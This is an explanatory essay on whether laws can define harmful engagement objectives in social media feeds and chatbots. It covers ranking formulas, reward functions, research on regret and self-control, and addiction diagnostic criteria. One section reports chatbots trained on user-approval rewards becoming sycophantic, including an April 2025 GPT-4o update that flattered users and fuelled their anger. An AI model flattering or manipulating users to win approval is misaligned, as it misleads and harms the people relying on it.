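# Can a harmful optimization target be defined precisely enough to regulate the systems that pursue it?

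## What an engagement objective is and where a rule can attach to it

Engineers build social media feeds and chatbots to maximize some quantity, called the optimization target or objective. When that quantity is user activity, such as minutes watched, clicks, replies or return visits, it is an engagement objective. Many platforms depend on holding people's attention because they earn their money from advertising, as Dong, Chen and colleagues note in *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of how teenagers understand platform settings. Lawmakers in many countries want to forbid engagement objectives where they lead to compulsive use, meaning repeated use that a person finds hard to control and that disrupts sleep, school, work or relationships. Such a ban must define what it forbids, and it is not obvious that anyone can write a definition precise enough to enforce.

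Arkansas forbade practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, but a court blocked the clause as too vague (Axios, *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law*, 2026). New York restricts an "addictive feed", which the New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* defines, roughly, as a feed that selects posts using information about the user or the user's device. The text includes no measure of addiction. A company can check its own code against New York's wording but not against Arkansas's, because whether a feed evokes compulsion depends on the people who use it.

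Legal theorists call these two styles rules and standards. A rule in this strict sense specifies in advance what is forbidden (more than two hours a day, for example), while a standard such as "reasonable care" leaves that to be judged afterwards. New York's definition is close to a rule, and Arkansas's clause is close to a standard.

### How a feed puts posts in order

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from the rest of the network. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to take each of about fifteen actions: like it, reply, repost, click, linger on it, follow the author, mark it as uninteresting, mute or block the author, report it, and so on. In the code that X (2026) published, a weighted sum turns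 those estimates into one number:

score = (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower a post's score. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the software sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

Instagram's feed works on the same principle. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta staff, describes a weighted sum in which some terms are probabilities and others are amounts, such as the seconds a viewer will probably spend on a post.

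The weights strongly affect a post's score. Twitter, now X, released its formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The published weights, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reuses in a simulation, were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A 1% chance of a reply therefore added 0.135 points to a post's score, more than the 0.05 points added by a 10% chance of a like.

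A made-up example with two terms, viewing time and later endorsement, shows how a weight changes what people see. The model predicts that post A will hold a user's attention for 40 seconds, with a 0.2 chance that the user will later endorse it as worth the time. It predicts that post B will hold the same user's attention for 25 seconds, with a 0.7 chance of endorsement.

| Post | Seconds | Chance of endorsement | Score on seconds alone | Score with 40 points per unit of endorsement |
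|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.2 | 40 | 40 + 8 = 48 |
| B | 25 | 0.7 | 25 | 25 + 28 = 53 |

A ranks first when posts are scored by seconds alone, but B ranks first once the endorsement term is added. The order flips at a weight of 30, where both posts score 46, though another pair would flip at a different weight or not at all. So a law that only required companies to "give weight to" endorsement would change nothing here if the company chose a weight of 5. A legal minimum of 40 would do little either, because a weight's effect depends on the units and the other terms in the formula. If the company counted time in minutes instead of seconds, a weight of about 0.67 would produce the same ranking that 40 does now.

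A formula can include time spent without being designed to maximize it. Chen and colleagues describe a term in Instagram's formula that predicts whether a viewer will tap "See more" to ask for more posts like a recommended one. Meta launched the term because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.63%, and accepted a 0.118% fall in time spent on the feed.

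The weight on a term can also be chosen to increase visits, even when the term itself predicts something else. Instagram uses an automated search to tune its weights in live tests against a few headline metrics. For five of the six terms that Chen and colleagues studied, the main metric was sessions, or separate visits to the app, which they treat as the best available proxy for the number of people who use Instagram each day. One of those five terms predicts whether the viewer will share a post outside Instagram. That looks more like a measure of endorsement than of time spent, yet Meta approved the bundle of changes containing it because of a 0.030% gain in sessions. Someone reading the formula would see that it includes sharing, but not that the term was included to increase return visits.

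Even a like is a looser proxy than it appears. Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer liked posts in the past. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

### Where the objective sits in a chatbot

Developers apply a chatbot's objective during training, rather than when sorting a list of posts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company gives the model a prompt and has it write several responses. A reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's behavior during training, rates each response, and the company then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. This spreads the effect of the reward across billions of numerical parameters, so an inspector would not find one labeled as the weight given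 to users' thumbs-up ratings.

The developer does have the weights. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's assistant with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance that a user would give the response a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. In a live test, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more hearts than the version without the term, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more. The tone became more bubbly and helpfulness scores fell. When Han and colleagues pushed the heart reward too far, the model began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" It is hard to say whether a ban on maximizing retention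 would cover this system, because the reward doesn't include retention but does include hearts, which were chosen partly for their link to it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, is more direct about its goal, which was to raise engagement with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team measured breadth (roughly, on what share of days a person engaged) and depth (how much people engaged, among those who engaged at all). Because a model can't be trained directly on a week of user behavior, the team trained other models as stand-ins. The main one predicted which of two responses paid annotators would find more engaging. Another, which helped to select training examples, predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The best new versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%. But a company that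 openly seeks engagement can still get less of it after training hard on a stand-in. In 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high figure, the main stand-in scored version 12's responses above those of the previous version, yet depth among real users fell by 2.9%.

A company can also produce behavior it didn't intend. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. A law against aiming at emotional dependence would probably not have covered this episode, since OpenAI had no such aim.

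### Four points where a law can attach

A company picks an objective and gives its system data and design features to pursue it. People then use the product for some length of time, and some of them are harmed. Legislators can intervene at any of these steps, and posts A and B show how much the choice of step matters.

A law on the objective would forbid the company to rank content by the seconds users spend on it, or require the ranking formula to include a term such as endorsement. This would directly address what critics object to. But an objective is part of a company's internal engineering, and Instagram's is partly in the formula and partly in the metrics Meta uses to tune it.

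A law on inputs and features would leave the formula alone. It might forbid the company to use a viewer's history to predict those 40 seconds, or forbid autoplay and endless scrolling. Outsiders can see and count many such features. Dong and colleagues cite a review of 43 papers that identified eleven attention-capturing design patterns, and an analysis of seventeen very large platforms that found 583 instances of 63 designs. The weakness of such a law is that a feed's inputs don't determine its objective. A ban on personal data would allow a feed that maximizes time by showing everyone the same posts in order of average watch time, but would forbid one that used personal data only to find posts its users would endorse.

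A limit on use is simpler still, since the app stops after two hours however it ranks posts. The limit applies equally to two hours of posts like B, which the user is glad to have seen, and two hours of posts like A.

Finally, a law can attach to the resulting harm and leave the company to work out how to avoid it. Arkansas did this, and a Los Angeles jury did so in a different legal form in March 2026, when it found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. Harm is the reason for having a law, but it is also the hardest of the four to define. Researchers write of "problematic", "compulsive" and "addictive" use, and Dong and colleagues note that the components of addiction can be difficult to separate cleanly. People who do not want to claim that harmful, poorly controlled use is an addiction now usually call it "problematic use".

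### Four tests of a definition

Wherever a definition attaches, it has to do well on four questions:

1. Can a firm know in advance whether it complies?
2. Does the definition catch the right cases?
3. Can anyone measure what it refers to?
4. Does it survive a firm's efforts to get round it?

A service may be able to measure how its users spend their time without being able to predict it, and this difference matters in a dispute over New York's law on "addictive feeds." The law covers services for which such feeds are a significant part of what they offer. The attorney general has set the threshold at 20% of the time that monthly active users spend on the service, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). NetChoice, an industry group, objects that no platform can measure that share in advance. In November 2026 it asked a federal judge to block the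 rules before they take effect on January 25, 2027, as *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports. The objection has some force for a service close to the threshold, since next month's share depends on what users do next month. But a service whose users spend 80% of their time in such feeds doesn't need a forecast to know that it is over the threshold, and any service can calculate last month's share from its own logs.

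Other quantities are hard to measure even afterwards. The effects on sessions that Meta acts on are mostly below 0.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points, and Meta can detect them only by running randomized experiments on large numbers of its own users. These measurements also go out of date. Meta launched one term in the study after finding a 0.066% gain in sessions more than once. Eight weeks later, after further tuning of the other weights, Chen and colleagues could no longer detect the gain.

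A definition is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones, and many definitions are both. For example, a ban on any ranking formula that includes viewing time would cover a feed whose owner had accepted less viewing time in order to show posts that people endorse. It would not cover a feed that ranked posts by the chance of an angry reply.

Such a ban would also be easy to evade. Instagram's formula already includes the probability that a viewer will stay on a post for more than ten seconds, which is a probability, like the chance of a like, rather than an amount of time. In Meta's experiment, people whose feed included this term in its full form spent 1.65% more time on the feed than people whose feed left it out. Once the prediction exists, Meta can add a new term to the formula within hours by changing the configuration.

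## How maximizing engagement can produce use that people regret

When a company tests a new ranking formula and people stay longer, the feed may have become better or just harder to put down. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to explain why the company can't tell which from usage data. They compare the company to a party host who watches a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest likes chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

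The company in this model wants its users to be happy. It maximizes the time they spend only because time is what it can observe, so a law that required proof of a bad motive would not cover it.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views a feed one item at a time. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the feed's "moreishness" and treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

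The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The user therefore gains v − W per item while interest lasts and loses W per item afterwards, when only impulse keeps the session going. Interest lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average, and impulse adds another p/(1−p). The expected session length T and the expected net value S are then:

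T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v − W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p)

Suppose that each item lasts a minute, that W is 1 and that v is 1.5. Here are three made-up feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Minutes the user wants | Extra minutes from impulse | Total minutes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lessons | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 5 − 1 = +4 |
| Travel videos | 0.875 | 0.75 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 4 − 3 = +1 |
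| Prank clips | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 − 9 = −8 |

People spend eleven minutes on both the cooking lessons and the prank clips, with opposite results. More detailed records of session length wouldn't help tell the two cases apart, because swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged.

In the model, the reflective self limits the damage because it also decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if it expects a loss. Nobody would deliberately open the prank feed, but people could still land in it through a video embedded on another site, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as entry without a chance to refuse. A user would also willingly open the travel feed, although it gives a quarter of the net value of the cooking lessons for the same time.

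Suppose the company starts with the cooking lessons at p = 0 and can change only p. At first, sessions last 10 minutes and are worth 5 to the user. As p rises to 5/6, sessions lengthen to 15 minutes and their net value falls to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p can vary, the setting that maximizes time leaves the user with no net benefit. The company would see use climb steadily until, without warning, its heaviest users deleted their accounts.

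Real changes to a feed rarely alter p alone. If the videos that are hardest to resist are also more enjoyable, time spent and value to the user can rise together at first and then diverge. Time can also be a poor measure of value without any temptation, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. But if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximizing time comes close to maximizing the user's benefit. A general ban on maximizing time would be over-inclusive because it would cover such feeds too.

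In a later model, from *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), people choose from a list, and a longer list can leave them worse off because the added item may tempt them away from a better one. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the user's reflective self tries to retrain the algorithm by repeatedly refusing tempting content. If that content holds the user twice as long as the alternative, even a user who always accepts the alternative has to refuse the tempting content more than half the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by offering the alternative.

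### What a watched video reveals

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An unwilling smoker wants the cigarette but also wants not to want it. Brown argues that people who act against their second-order desires fail, in one respect, to be their authentic selves. On this account, feeds encourage such failures by design, because they learn from behavior that correlates poorly with second-order desires.

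The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices don't reveal preferences. An onlooker can't tell, for example, whether a smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown applies the point to someone who scrolls past one video and then stops for twelve seconds at another. The viewer may like such videos and want more of them, or may think them a waste of time and have stopped only because this one was eye-catching. The viewer may also have watched it out of hatred, or have looked up to talk to a spouse. A system that records only the twelve seconds will treat all of these as the same event.

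"By design" is a little too strong for feeds that give weight to explicit objections. X's formula, for example, includes a prediction of whether a user will mark a post as uninteresting. Brown also sees a benefit in learning from behavior. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. A feed that relied only on what she had already said about herself might not have prompted her to question her sexuality.

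### What users say they want to see

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether 806 Twitter users wanted the tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking chose for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

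On average, readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread), but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site. People therefore spent more time on tweets they wanted barely more overall, and they wanted the political ones less. The overall ratings contradict the broader claim that people dislike engagement ranking.

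Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. They also compared tweets at a single moment, unlike the experiments that move people to a chronological feed for weeks.

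*Compass* (2026), a newer system, prompts people to reflect on their feed as they scroll and adjusts the feed to their answers. Content that users had said they wanted more of made up 49.3% of what they saw, compared with 20.3% for people using a version without the prompts. But the users who got the prompts didn't rate their time as significantly better spent.

### How much use people would rather avoid

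In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure the gap between how much people use social media and how much they would choose in advance to use it. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments.

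One treatment was a payment of $2.50 for each hour that people cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received them still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, in which use today increases the demand for use tomorrow.

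The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit when it stopped them. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if their choices in the moment always matched their plans.

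Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment measured 22 of those minutes directly. The rest come from a model in which habits amplify self-control problems over the long run, and they depend on assumptions such as how quickly a habit fades. The estimate could be too high because the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably enlarged the effect. It could also be too low, since it rises when the sample is adjusted to look more like the US population.

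In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users have some protection because their reflective self anticipates how much they will use an app before they open it. The experiment also produced a finding that weakens this protection. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. The error is small, but a person who underestimates the pull of an app may open it willingly and still end up worse off.

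The study didn't compare feeds with different objectives, so it's unclear how much of the 48 minutes comes from engagement ranking and how much from having friends, news and videos always within reach. A ban on engagement objectives could remove much of the unwanted time or hardly any.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

People can regret a platform without any lack of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They used a procedure that rewards honest answers, and they changed what everyone else would do:

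| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the researchers have also offered other participating students money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram would pay to have everyone, including themselves, leave the platform. The reason they most often gave for staying was fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap because each person is better off on the platform while others are there, even though many would prefer that it didn't exist.

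The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the students were simply expressing a dislike of technology companies. Map apps do little harm to people who don't use them, and their average value stayed positive even when everyone would lose access. The sample is a more serious concern. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are willing to leave a platform may like it less than others do.

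A law on ranking might not free users from this trap. Even if Instagram replaced its engagement objective with one that users endorse, a student who quit while others stayed would still miss out.

### The case that heavy use is valued

*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) reports much more favorable results. In its survey of 19,923 users, drawn to represent the US internet population, people wanted between $78 a month (for X) and $101 a month (for Facebook) to give up a platform. People who spent more time on a platform also valued it more.

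These figures don't refute the trap, because the researchers asked each person to leave while everyone else stayed, and Bursztyn's students also wanted money in that situation. The link between time and value is suggestive, but a heavy smoker would probably ask for more money to stop than a light smoker would, and that wouldn't prove that the heavy smoker benefits more.

Better recommendations can also increase use for a good reason. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which an improved recommender increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to less popular titles that better matched people's tastes. In Kleinberg's terms, this looks like a rise in v rather than p, though viewing figures alone can't establish that.

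In their policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) themselves warn against concluding that overuse makes social media harmful on balance. They estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, although those estimates, too, leave out the harm to people who don't use it.

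The effects on wellbeing are also modest. Paying people to cut their use raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. Giving them limits raised it by 0.04, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. People concentrated better, but neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The survey covered only adults and at most six weeks of reduced use, so it can't rule out larger effects over years or in children.

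The evidence on children is mixed. Scientific American's *Is social media addictive?* describes an analysis of 11,876 American children in which a child's increased social media use was followed by more signs of depression a year later, while earlier depression didn't predict more use. This order is consistent with social media causing harm, although something else in the children's lives could have caused both. In a study of more than 100,000 Australian students, older teenagers who used social media moderately, for up to 12.5 hours a week after school, scored higher on wellbeing than those who didn't use it at all, but this may be because teenagers with more friends have more reason to be online.

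Within a single day, unhappiness can come before social media use. In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), interviewees described opening social media to put off a task they didn't want to do. Some of the heavy use that accompanies distress, whether or not one calls it an addiction, will therefore be a response to that distress.

### Evidence that behavior can't supply

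A legal definition of a harmful engagement objective therefore needs evidence about whether people wanted the use that the system produced, as well as counts of minutes, visits and clicks. The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues suggests distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would choose in advance to have it. Both kinds can increase time spent by the same amount.

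One way to apply the distinction is to ask people how long they meant to stay. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through 1,445 social media sessions in a week. After each session, participants rated their regret and whether they had spent more or less time than they intended. The gap between intended and actual time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When both were in the same statistical model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, while the one for the gap barely changed. Ahmed's team also summarizes an earlier study of 86,402 sessions, in which Lukoff and colleagues found that length didn't predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt. But participants in Ahmed's study reported their intentions only afterwards, and someone who regrets a session may decide in hindsight that they had meant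 to stop sooner, so it would be safer to ask before the session begins.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose interruptions as another source of evidence. If many users leave as soon as a feed suggests a break, they were probably continuing on impulse. But a prompt to stop can also increase use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a large short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Users who saw the videos turned out to like celebrity content, the recommender learned this from their behavior and showed them more of it, and the increase in use outlasted the campaign by weeks. Luo and colleagues interpret the change as a better match between the feed and its users' tastes, but they did not measure whether users were glad they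 had stayed up.

Suppose a law forbade ranking changes that increase the time people spend beyond what they had planned. It would distinguish the cooking lessons, with one unplanned minute in eleven, from the prank clips, with nine. But it would also block some improvements. If better cooking videos raised v from 1.5 to 1.7 and p from 0.5 to 0.6, unplanned time would grow from 1 minute to 1.5, while the net value of a session would rise from 4 to 5.5. To allow that change, a regulator would also have to ask users whether the time had been worth it.

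People's answers will differ. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of their participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A change that most users welcome could still add hours of unwanted use for a minority, so the law would also have to specify whose answers count.

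## How clinicians turned compulsive use into diagnostic criteria

Long before lawmakers took an interest in social media feeds, psychiatrists were trying to separate heavy use from use that a person can't control. They modeled their list of symptoms for gambling on the criteria for dependence on alcohol and other drugs, then drew on both to write a list for video games. Researchers later reworded the video game list for social media.

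The social media list has no official standing. *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals includes social media addiction. The American Psychiatric Association publishes one, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the other, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD).

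### From drugs to gambling to games

In 1980 the DSM listed pathological gambling as an impulse-control disorder, like kleptomania. In 2013 DSM-5 renamed it gambling disorder and grouped it with the addictions. Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?* attributes the change to evidence that gambling activates the brain's reward system much as drugs do. Many of the criteria for drug addiction carry over easily to gambling. For example, drug users who develop tolerance need larger doses for the same effect, just as gamblers need larger bets for the same excitement. Some gambling criteria, such as chasing losses, have no drug counterpart. A person who meets at least four gambling criteria within a year can receive the diagnosis.

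The group that revised the addiction chapter also considered shopping, exercise, work and general internet use, but the only other condition it added was internet gaming disorder. Petry, Rehbein and colleagues, four of whom belonged to the group, explain the decision in *An international consensus for assessing internet gaming disorder*. The group had reviewed more than 250 publications, some of which described deaths after days of play without enough food or sleep. The studies shared no definition of the disorder, with some requiring only one or a few symptoms and others all of them, and prevalence estimates ranged from under 1% to about 10%.

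The group settled on nine criteria. It drew them largely from an earlier study of internet addiction and worded them to parallel the drug and gambling criteria:

| Criterion | What the player reports | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preoccupation | Thinks about games through much of the day, even when not playing | Gambling |
| 2. Withdrawal | Feels restless, irritable or sad when cutting down or unable to play | Drugs and gambling |
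| 3. Tolerance | Needs more time, more exciting games or better equipment for the same excitement | Drugs and gambling |
| 4. Failure to cut down | Wants to play less but can't | Drugs and gambling |
| 5. Loss of other interests | Drops hobbies or sees friends less because of games | Drugs |
| 6. Continuing despite problems | Keeps playing while aware of lost sleep, arguments or neglected duties | Drugs |
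| 7. Deception | Lies about playing or hides it | Gambling |
| 8. Escape | Plays to forget problems or relieve guilt, anxiety or low mood | Gambling |
| 9. Serious loss | Risks or loses an important relationship, job or place in education | Gambling |

A person must meet five or more of the nine criteria within a year. HMP Global Learning Network's *Internet gaming disorder and DSM-5* quotes the DSM's further requirement that the gaming lead to "clinically significant impairment or distress". Impairment here means significant disruption of ordinary life. DSM-5 lists the disorder as a condition for further study, which invites research without fully recognizing it. Mark Griffiths, a psychologist who studies behavioral addictions, told Live Science that the next edition will "definitely" recognize it fully.

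The criteria leave much to the interviewer's judgment. Petry and colleagues explain that a child's angry outburst when a parent cuts off the internet is not withdrawal, and that neglected chores don't count unless they cause real difficulty. Playing for longer than intended is not a sign of tolerance either, because many players without a problem do it, sometimes the first time they play. So a clinician can't rely only on the gap between planned and actual time, which predicted regret in the study by Ahmed and colleagues.

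### The shorter definition in ICD-11

WHO's member states approved the eleventh revision of the ICD in 2019, with gaming disorder as a full diagnosis. The 2026 text, which Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder* reproduces, describes three features:

- impaired control over gaming, such as when it starts, how long it lasts and when it stops
- increasing priority for gaming, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities
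- continued or increased gaming despite negative consequences

The pattern must result in "marked distress or significant impairment" in an important area of life. It must normally have been evident for at least 12 months, but a clinician can accept a shorter period if the person meets every requirement and the symptoms are severe. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* summarizes the same diagnosis but mentions only impairment. A student whose gaming causes great distress but no trouble at school, at home or with friends could therefore qualify under the full text but not under the summary.

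The same person can qualify for a diagnosis under one manual but not the other, as two invented players show. Ana thinks about games all day, gets irritable without them, needs ever longer sessions, lies about how much she plays and plays to escape anxiety. All this distresses her, but she can stop when she decides to, and she still sees her friends and does her work. She meets five DSM criteria, enough for a diagnosis, but lacks the features that ICD-11 requires. Ben can't cut down, has given up his hobbies and keeps playing even though it often makes him late for work and his employer has complained. He fits ICD-11 but meets only three of the DSM criteria, or four if he is about to lose his job.

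ICD-11 also covers offline games and doesn't require tolerance, withdrawal or deception. It is closer to the ordinary meaning of compulsive use because every diagnosis requires impaired control.

### What a rule of five out of nine allows

A diagnostic rule is monothetic if it requires every criterion on a list and polythetic if it requires only a certain number of them. The DSM rule is polythetic, requiring at least five of nine criteria. A patient can satisfy it in 256 ways, half of the 512 possible combinations of symptoms: 126 with exactly five criteria, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine.

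Two patients who each meet exactly five of the nine criteria must share at least one, since 5 + 5 − 9 = 1. One might meet criteria 1 to 5 and the other criteria 5 to 9, with only the loss of other interests in common. Such a small overlap is unusual, because only 5 of the 126 possible sets of five criteria share just one criterion with any given set. If all sets were equally common, two such patients would share 2.8 criteria on average.

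The flexibility is deliberate, because the same condition can look different in different people and a clinician, unlike a regulator who sees only the count, can see which symptoms a patient has. The count also gives preoccupation the same weight as a lost job. Petry and colleagues say that the DSM group chose five as a conservative threshold, because a lower one would include people without significant impairment, and that researchers still had to find the best number.

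### From games to social media

Van den Eijnden, Lemmens and Valkenburg (2016) extended the gaming disorder criteria to social media in *The Social Media Disorder Scale*. They assumed that gaming disorder and compulsive social media use are both forms of internet addiction and so should have the same criteria. Petry and colleagues had warned against applying the gaming criteria to any other behavior unless researchers first established their validity and threshold for that behavior. Whether the criteria are valid for social media is still disputed.

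Van den Eijnden's team wrote three yes-or-no questions for each criterion, tested them on Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 17 and kept the one that fitted each criterion best. The resulting nine-question test takes about 45 seconds, and anyone who answers yes to at least five questions counts as disordered. In three surveys, 7.3%, 11.6% and 10.3% of the adolescents met that threshold. Unlike the DSM, the test does not separately require impairment. In the third survey, fewer than half of the 62 adolescents who counted as disordered said they regularly had arguments about their social media use.

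Boniel-Nissim, Marino and colleagues (2024) used the same nine questions with a higher threshold in *A focus on adolescent social media use and gaming*, a report for WHO's European office. The report covers pupils aged 11, 13 and 15, with social media results from 40 countries and regions. It classes pupils with six or more symptoms as problematic social media users, and their share rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. For games, it classes pupils with five or more symptoms as at risk, and 12% met that threshold. Because the rules differ, the 11% and 12% are not directly comparable.

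The survey also separates problematic use from intense use. Another 32% of pupils were in online contact with someone almost all day but reported fewer than six symptoms. In an earlier analysis, intense users had more support from friends and classmates than any other group. A cap on hours would treat intense users like problematic users.

### How the cut-off sets the prevalence

Another common questionnaire, the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, has six questions, one for each component of addiction in Griffiths's theory: salience (social media dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. People answer each question from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30.

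Researchers turn these answers into a verdict in several ways. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* uses both a liberal rule, a score of 3 or more on at least four questions, and a conservative one, 3 or more on all six. *Social media addiction* uses a total of 19, a threshold from a Hungarian study of about 6,000 adolescents. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses 18 and notes that no cut-off has universal validation. Three invented users show how the rules conflict:

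| Answers | Total | 3 or more on four questions | 3 or more on all six | Total of 18 | Total of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 14 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5, 5, 5, 2, 1, 1 | 19 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Published prevalence estimates vary with how strictly studies define addiction. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (2021), a meta-analysis of 63 samples with 34,798 people, grouped studies by how they classified cases. The pooled prevalence was 5% in studies that required every criterion, 13% in those that used a cut-off for severe addiction or required high scores on most criteria, and 25% in those that used a moderate cut-off or a looser count of criteria.

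Those studies surveyed different people, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. The meta-analysis also found 31% in collectivist countries and 14% in individualist ones. Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, removed this difficulty by scoring the same Bergen answers in four ways:

| Rule | 573 UK adults | 474 US adults |
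|---|---|---|
| 4 or more on all six questions | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 or more on at least four | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 or more on all six | 5.1% | 2.5% |
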